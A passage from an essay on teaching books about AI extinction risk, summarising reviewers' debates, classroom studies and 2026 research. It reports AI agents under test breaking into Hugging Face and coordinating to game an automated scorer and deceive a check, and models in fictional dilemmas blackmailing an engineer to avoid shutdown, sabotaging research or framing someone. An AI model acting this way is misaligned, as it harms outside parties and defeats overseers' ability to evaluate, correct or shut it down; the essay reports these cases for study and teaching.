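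The 59% is the chance that this particular argument works, not the chance of extinction, because AI could also cause a disaster in other ways. Optimists also need several assumptions to hold. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant says nobody can be more than 90% confident that all of them hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. Another replies that the book does not argue for a 10% risk. That is true, but a reader could still support a ban at 10% if nothing milder would reduce the risk much.

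Yudkowsky and Soares would ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier says that researchers at more mainstream safety organisations think such a policy would be impossible to carry out and would wreck the world economy. Harms replies that most people would never notice the rule, since eight such chips cost over $200,000, and could keep using existing AI.

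dvd has a background in national security and hoped to learn how a treaty would work. The book offers little detail, though MIRI has put a draft treaty online. dvd was surprised that the authors compare AI to nuclear weapons without mentioning the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put all nuclear projects under the supervision of a United Nations commission. It failed, in circumstances that dvd considers much more favourable than today's. Shlegeris says more detail would not change his mind, because he thinks the chip limits are the wrong thing to push for.

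The argument about the ban also depends on the earlier premises. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, another reviewer accepted the book's first two parts but wanted a politically realistic proposal. The reply was that compromise makes sense only if smaller measures would improve the odds substantially. A policy course should probably include the last part of the book, because a class that skips it will miss this dispute.

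### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, ten months after the book came out, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

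Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as trying to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

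Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and some of the agents recognised that doing so was outside their assignment. This is good evidence that training can produce determined behaviour that developers don't want. But it also supports Collier, because wanting to pass a test is not an alien goal.

The incident is also relevant to dvd's question about copies. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks so that the others would learn something, which is more cooperation than dvd expected from separate copies. But most of the agents faced the same problem, and METR doesn't describe them as trying to preserve their weights. A reader of the *Brief independent investigation* wanted to honour one agent that had called the attack malicious and refused to take part.

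The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they spent a great deal of effort trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had never built. They were capable enough to attack a real company but nowhere near capable enough to take over the world, which puts them in the middle period that dvd expected. METR's report therefore does not directly support the claim that people would lose to a superintelligence.

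In MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares said people had met earlier signs of trouble with "a collective shrug" and predicted that slightly better escape attempts would not make the news. This incident did make the news. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, OpenAI published its own report, and in November California sued the company, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about how much attention such an incident would get, but not obviously wrong about the effects of that attention, since companies have kept building more capable models.

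They also complained that AI companies don't trace the causes of failures the way aviation investigators do. The Decoder reports that since the break-in, METR has urged companies to log such incidents and investigate what in training led to the worst ones, which suggests that companies did not yet do this routinely. One of the report's readers complained that OpenAI could redact the investigators' findings, and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

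### Alignment training that carried over

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can get the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of something close to this at Anthropic. It reports that in earlier experiments, models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

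The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI also explaining its values | About 3% |
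| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of close matches, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The conversations were much less like the tests, but the model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on close matches lowered the test scores without improving behaviour in that audit, so it could have hidden a problem from people looking for it.

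In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories of AIs behaving well. These cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results partly support the authors, because simply showing a model good behaviour did little. But they also count against the idea that training can't change how a model behaves in situations that don't closely resemble the training. The researchers think Claude had misbehaved largely because it mistook the test for the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. If so, the bad behaviour came from human writing, as Collier's argument would suggest.

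Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved the larger problem. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they say that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. On the page about whether AIs will care, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, and that it may behave very differently once it has many more options.

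This answer makes their view hard to test. If good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence about a superintelligence, students should ask whether bad behaviour, such as the break-in, is better evidence. The authors can defend giving bad behaviour some extra weight. An engineer learns more when a small model of a bridge collapses than when it stands, because the full-size bridge will be harder to build. But the authors should also be able to say what kind of success with weaker systems would make them more hopeful, and an instructor could set that as an essay question.

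### How the five books argue

All five books have a point of view, so the 2025 book differs from the others in degree. This table roughly compares them based on their main arguments.

| Book | Conclusion | Certainty | Treatment of opponents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | People must solve the control problem before machines surpass them | Low on dates, moderate on danger | Considers objections at length, mostly in the abstract | Research on control; speed up protective technology and slow dangerous technology |
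| *Life 3.0* | The future is open and the public should help choose it | Low | Friendly to several camps | Safety research and public debate |
| *Human Compatible* | Machines with fixed objectives are a mistake | High on the problem, fairly high on the solution | Names sceptics and rebuts them | Machines that are unsure what people want |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Learning systems already go wrong, and the problem may grow | Moderate | Reports sympathetically on researchers with different worries | Many technical and social measures |
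| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Very high | Often dismissive | A worldwide ban |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimistic AI developers to alchemists who announced grand principles for turning lead into gold. In MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5*, they call the reasons people give for expecting a superintelligence to treat us well "hopes and copes". Harms points out that they also describe as heroes the researchers who study the insides of AI systems. In MIRI's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they describe themselves as technophiles and deny writing a tribal attack on AI.

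Of the other four, Russell is closest to them in tone. A student could finish *Human Compatible* thinking that only careless people disagree with it, and might read it less critically because Russell sounds more moderate.

### What a class gains and what it misses

The book states its thesis in the title and seldom hedges, so students can find each premise, write it in one sentence and say what would make it false. This is much harder with *The Alignment Problem*. Reviewers also disagree about which step of the argument fails, so students can't pass off a single standard rebuttal as their own thinking. The exchange between Collier and Harms is particularly good for teaching because Collier publicly withdraws part of her claim and explains which part she still believes.

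Newcomers can't easily see what the book leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares say it covers the entire core argument by itself, and they leave many objections to the online supplement. The reviewer dvd was familiar with international cooperation and so noticed that the Baruch Plan was missing, but admitted not being competent enough to be sure about the more technical claims. A first-year student is in that position on nearly every page, and won't know that Shlegeris considers the book's case against AI-assisted alignment research incomplete.

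Students may also suspect that their grade depends on agreeing with the book, especially if the instructor works on AI risk or has praised it. No study has measured how often this happens with any of the five books. The instructor can reduce the pressure by stating their own view, inviting criticism of it, and grading students on how well they reconstruct and test an argument. An essay should be able to get top marks whether it defends or rejects the ban.

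Outside money makes the suspicion worse. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that wealthy donors worried about AI catastrophe were paying for student groups and fellowships at leading universities, and that critics thought this drew attention away from present harms. The report was mostly about clubs and careers, so it doesn't show that donors choose course readings. But an instructor who accepts the help MIRI offers reading groups should disclose it on the syllabus and either lead the discussion themselves or find someone independent to lead it.

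None of this rules the book out. It would be a poor choice as the only text on AI in a campus read, because many readers would never encounter a serious opposing argument. Its one-sidedness does much less harm in a seminar, where the instructor knows what the book leaves out and can assign a reply.

### A fair pairing

The opposing text should answer the same question at a similar level. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, lists the book alongside *The Alignment Problem* and Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*. Bender and Hanna are opponents, but they mainly attack the industry's hype, so a class could spend most of its time on whether AI is useful.

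Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the book in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a title that sums up their complaint. They accept that the book comes closer than anything else to a standard case for AI doom. They also say that critics accuse their own work of threatening the world, so students should know that the three have a stake in the debate. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours includes their essay among several critiques in the reading list for *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, along with more by Yudkowsky and Soares.

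"AI as Normal Technology", the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that Barak assigned at Harvard, is probably the best text to assign alongside such a book because it offers a rival account of the future and not just a rebuttal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it, and doubt that anyone would hand important decisions to an AI that had failed at smaller ones. They would also rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, which they think would concentrate power.

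An instructor could assign this essay with Chapters 5, 6 and 10 of the book, which cover why an AI would have no use for people, why people would lose, and why alignment is so hard. Half the class would read the chapters first and half the essay, so that students don't all finish with the same side's argument. Each student would then write a one-page summary of their second text that its authors would accept as fair.

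In the next session, both sides would have to address the evidence from 2026. Students defending Narayanan and Kapoor would explain why a company's ordinary precautions failed to keep 1,200 agents apart, and could answer that people investigated the failure and can fix it, as they do with other technologies. Students defending Yudkowsky and Soares would explain why advice about other people's dilemmas made Claude behave better when it faced dilemmas itself. The class could vote before and after, as Henderson's students do at Princeton. The instructor would make clear that votes are anonymous and don't affect grades.

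## What students take from these books

Most research on how people respond to writing about AI risk measures whether they changed their minds, not whether they understood the argument. A vote before and after a class debate has the same limitation. The closest thing to a study of one of the five books is a survey of the audience at a public talk, and only four of the 89 people in its main comparison were undergraduates. Otherwise, teachers have to rely on accounts of classes that read other texts, one study of a large introductory AI course, and research on trade books about food and chemistry.

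### What one instructor heard in 2026

An instructor of global politics at an American public university has described how students there thought about AI in spring and summer 2026, based on several classes and a day-long workshop. Everyone in the classes had to submit written comments before the discussion, so a few talkative students couldn't set the tone. They had heard lectures on AI risk and nearly finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The readings varied by course, so the students were not necessarily reacting to any of the five books.

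These students did not think AI had progressed quickly in recent years. They had used chatbots for schoolwork since soon after ChatGPT came out, and the models of 2023 could already do most of what they wanted. After the instructor had them try GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they grudgingly agreed that AI had improved. A history lesson backfired, because students who heard that computers had mastered chess before they were born wondered why so little had happened since. The instructor suspects that students also ask more of a chatbot at 19 than they did at 16, and so don't notice it getting better.

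A class that thinks this way may see little point in Bostrom's chapter on how fast AI could improve itself. The teacher could begin by giving an old model and a current one the same task, which should be much harder than high-school homework.

The students also discussed Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. They objected that a system clever enough to extract the iron from human blood would understand that nobody had asked for that. Bostrom anticipated this objection by distinguishing between understanding a goal and sharing it. The instructor thinks many students assume that right and wrong are objective, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what is right and do it. If so, they were rejecting the orthogonality thesis without having heard its name, and could test their view against Bostrom's argument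 for it in Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*.

Students were just as sure that AI has no desires, because it does nothing until somebody types a prompt. They also rejected the weaker idea that it might act as if it wanted something, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "want". When the summer class heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, the usual reaction was that a model had hacked because OpenAI told it to.

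The students were still worried about AI. At least a plurality expected that, before they graduated, it would take the jobs they were hoping for. They liked the idea of a pause, but they wanted to pause deployment, to give people time to change their career plans. They thought research could mostly continue, since a better model would be less likely to cause an accident if put in charge of a power plant. Yudkowsky and Soares want nearly the reverse. Students also suspected that companies talked about "rogue" AI to avoid blame for defective products.

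The instructor calls the account a synthetic consensus and gives few counts. No one surveyed the students before teaching began, so nobody can tell which of these opinions they already held. Another university teacher, who had assigned *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", replied that many students found *AI 2027* too much like science fiction, though the arguments for existential risk convinced some of them.

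At Charles University in Prague, two assistant professors and about 18 AI students discussed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in training large models, comparing it with a petition for open-source AI and a paper on present harms such as bias. JanPro, a participant who supported the letter, thought one professor presented the institute as suspicious. After an hour, more than half the students still concluded that the risk of extinction was serious. Only two people had favoured the letter at the start, and JanPro mentions just one who later came to support it. Students can evidently accept that the risk is serious without supporting a pause, though this is one supporter's recollection of one class.

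### Students who argued the machine's side

In spring 2011, Geoff Anders tried to persuade two undergraduate classes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would soon cause human extinction. He spent three sessions on this with each class and surveyed the students before and after (Anders, 2011, *AGI threat persuasion study*). By the end, they expected AGI to have a larger and worse effect on the world. Both changes were statistically significant, but the abstract doesn't give their size.

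Anders wanted the students to come up with the ideas themselves. He asked them to make plans for an AI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player, then looked for flaws in them. He pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power and stop the AI from reaching its goal. When someone added a backup generator, he asked what the AI would do if people didn't want to install one. In effect, the students were working out why a machine with a harmless goal might seek power over people.

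Readers discussing the study online, in *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, accused Anders of bias. He had told students in advance that the AI arguments were "awesome", shown them ominous clips from *Terminator 2*, given them no time outside class to think of counterarguments, and quoted no expert who disagreed. One reader wanted control groups in which a teacher would try just as hard to convince students that aliens were about to invade or that the biblical End Times were near. If those students' views shifted as much, the result would be evidence of teachers' influence rather than of anything about AI.

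Anders replied that he had been testing a method of persuasion, not how students respond to balanced evidence, and that he was interested in trying it with another threat. In the revised abstract, he acknowledges using "rational and non-rational methods". So the criticism is fair, but the exercise is still decent evidence that a determined teacher can change a class's views in three sessions, which is a reason to worry about one-sided teaching with any of the five books.

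Another reader expected people to move towards any position they have to defend, unless it conflicts with a deeply held belief. That is also a problem for classroom debates, so a teacher who assigns half the class to defend Yudkowsky and Soares should probably have everyone swap sides before the final vote.

### Easier readings at Texas

The University of Texas at Austin has published a more systematic study of a course for students with no technical background. In autumn 2023 it offered a one-credit online seminar, open to staff as well as students, with a different guest lecturer each week. Xu, Procko and colleagues report in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* that the lectures lacked a connecting story and the readings were often too hard. The university then expanded the seminar into a three-credit undergraduate course, with one instructor leading the weekly discussion.

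The new course replaced the most technical articles with easier ones, which students annotated together in Perusall, a website Barak's class at Harvard also used. The homework required no programming knowledge, and students wrote a final paper on the ethics of an AI tool. For the week on alignment and existential threats, UT Austin's *Pre-Class Modules* lists a news article, sections of two research papers, and parts of Bill Joy's magazine essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", but none of the five books.

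At the end of the course, 181 students rated the importance of each part from 1 to 5. The readings averaged 3.82, behind the live class at 4.37 and the lecture videos at about 4.1, but ahead of the reflection essays and comprehension questions. About two-thirds called the readings important and 9% called them unimportant. In written comments, more than a quarter of respondents said the readings helped, though some found them long or technical.

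Students rated the readings slightly less difficult than the seminar's participants had, at 3.04 against 3.29, where 3 is neutral and 5 is very difficult. The two groups were different people taking courses of different lengths, so the easier texts may not explain the whole change. Xu and colleagues asked for opinions and did not test what anyone learned from the readings. Students may find a text easier because it explains an idea better or because it leaves out the hard part, and difficulty ratings don't distinguish between these reasons.

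The study does support one argument for assigning a whole book. Separate readings and guest lectures had seemed disconnected, and students liked having one person tie the topics together. But that person was an instructor, not a book's author, and some students still wanted clearer links between the readings and the rest of the course.

### A campus read, one year later

In 2007 the University of Pennsylvania sent about 2,000 new students Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a 464-page trade book about where food comes from. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues surveyed 320 first-years in a psychology course at the start of the year, along with 274 other students who had not been assigned the book (*Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*, 2013). A year later they surveyed the next class, which included 172 second-years who had been assigned the book as first-years.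 Students rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 10.

| Agreement, 0–10 | Assigned the book, 2007 | Others, 2007 | Assigned it a year earlier, 2008 | Others, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven attitudes | 5.41 | 4.30 | 4.62 | 4.55 |
| American food is getting worse | 6.74 | 4.79 | 5.57 | 5.03 |
| Opposed to subsidies that promote eating corn | 5.04 | 3.77 | 4.11 | 3.54 |
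| Inclined to buy organic food | 5.42 | 4.12 | 4.51 | 4.59 |

The overall gap was about one point at first and had practically vanished a year later. Smaller gaps remained in beliefs about food quality and subsidies. Hormes and colleagues suggest that these subjects were new to most students and that beliefs about them didn't require anyone to change what they ate.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction resembles those two beliefs because it is new to many students and conflicts with few habits, so it might last longer than, say, a decision to stop using chatbots. But students hear about AI all the time, and what else they read about it over the next year could weaken the effect of one book.

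This study has a comparison group and a long follow-up, so it provides much stronger evidence than the classroom reports on AI. But the university assigned the book by year of entry rather than at random, and the students surveyed in 2008 were not the ones surveyed in 2007. First-years also attended a lecture and group discussions, so the book may not account for the whole effect. The survey measured whether students agreed with Pollan's themes, which they could do without being able to explain how a subsidy works.

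### Trade books in a chemistry course

The US Air Force Academy used trade books instead of a standard textbook in first-year honours chemistry. *Primary Literature as the Course Design Centerpiece in a General Chemistry Course* (Knoerzer, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the course was built first on *Caveman Chemistry* and later on *Napoleon's Buttons*, which is about molecules that changed history. Students read research papers alongside the chapters and spent about 70% of their time in the laboratory.

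The instructors found that a book gave the papers a connecting story. They also found the chemistry in *Napoleon's Buttons* far too simple for a college course, so they wrote a supplement for each chapter. Students in the first year also had to buy a conventional textbook, which they complained was a waste of money.

The papers caused more trouble. The instructors at first assigned two for about half the chapters, but this was far too demanding, and they soon cut the number to one per chapter. They say that finding a moderately acceptable paper typically takes four to six hours, and that the course's success depends more on the papers than on the book. The students were hand-picked from the top 5% of the academy's entrants, and their instructors believed in the method. Even so, the arrangement would suit *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible*, whose chapters could supply the argument while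 short handouts explained how developers now train models.

### How much students read

Students can't learn much from a book they don't read. Pennsylvania gave all its first-years a copy of *The Omnivore's Dilemma* and a summer to read it. Afterward, 54% said they had read all or most of it, 40% some or a little, and 6% none, though students may have overstated how much they read. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much shorter, which should help, but Pollan's book was a bestseller by an unusually good writer, and many students still didn't read most of it.

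Students may often skip required reading too. *Students’ reading comprehension level and reading demands in teacher education programs* includes a survey of 62 student teachers. Only 12 thought their classmates read everything required, 30 thought it was possible to pass with minimal reading, and 23 said students commonly divided the readings among a group and swapped summaries. The sample is small and these are guesses about other people, but they match what happened at Charles University, where almost nobody read an optional critique.

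*Is HPS a valuable component of a STEM education?* surveyed 52 science students who were finishing a series of courses on the history and philosophy of science. They generally valued the courses, but the things that put them off included the density of the readings as well as their length. *Superintelligence* would probably put off science students for the same reasons, even those who found its subject exciting.

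### How far arguments move people

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience survey mentioned at the start. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience had another 13 minutes to ask questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

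The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and the rest gave the same answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
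| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this increase as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. A teacher might find it worrying, because an hour is not long enough to become much surer about a question that divides researchers.

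The audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, one of its two authors was promoting the book, and it didn't measure how many people had read the book. The results fit Lens Academy's belief that the book works on newcomers, but they are weak evidence of how it would affect students who had signed up for a class on something else.

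The blogger Scott Alexander ran a stronger test well before ChatGPT existed. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that about 3,000 of his readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference between the four AI essays. All four raised concern more than the control did, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

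Alexander's readers liked his writing, and many already knew the subject, so they were not typical undergraduates. One of them suggested that some people might have agreed more just to be polite. Still, about 70% finished reading their essay, and because the study had a control group, it is the best evidence here on how much a text alone can change people's level of concern.

Specialists may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each a short text by Russell, Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a neutral news article. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their views significantly. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. About 63% of the experts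 had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, whereas a student who finishes *Superintelligence* would understand the idea, whether or not they agreed with it.

Asking people whether a text changed their minds can make persuasion look much easier than measuring their views before and after. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people read a text for about three minutes and then asked whether it had changed their concern. About 79% said they were more concerned. They had not rated their concern beforehand, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. At Harvard, where people gave an estimate before and after, only a third raised theirs after an hour. An end-of-term questionnaire that asks students whether a book changed their minds would have the same flaw as Wilson's.

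### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

Some teachers avoid these books because they fear that talk of extinction will distract students from present harms. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic says that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The students in the 2026 account suspected that companies were creating the distraction on purpose.

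*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which were the bigger concern throughout. A headline is far shorter than a book, but a teacher has little reason to expect that a week on Bostrom will make students stop caring about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that talk of catastrophe could still affect funding and regulators' attention. Experiments with headlines cannot resolve the students' separate suspicion about companies' motives.

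Students may respond more to dangers that could affect their own lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They were studying how to mobilise the public, not how to teach, but their finding fits the students who feared unemployment more than rogue AI. A course could start with those fears and use Christian's chapters on hiring and bail decisions to lead into the larger problem.

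Nearly all of these studies record what people say they believe. Research on another subject has looked at what students do. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports that the share of students' campus food purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% after ordinary philosophy teaching on the ethics of eating meat.

Few students get to decide anything about superintelligence, so AI risk has no obvious everyday choice, like buying lunch, that would show whether a course changed their behavior. A teacher who cares more about whether students understand the arguments than whether they agree could ask them, in the first week and again in the last, to respond to the claim that a clever enough machine would know what people meant. A colleague who didn't know which answers came first could then grade them on whether the student distinguishes understanding a goal from sharing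 it.
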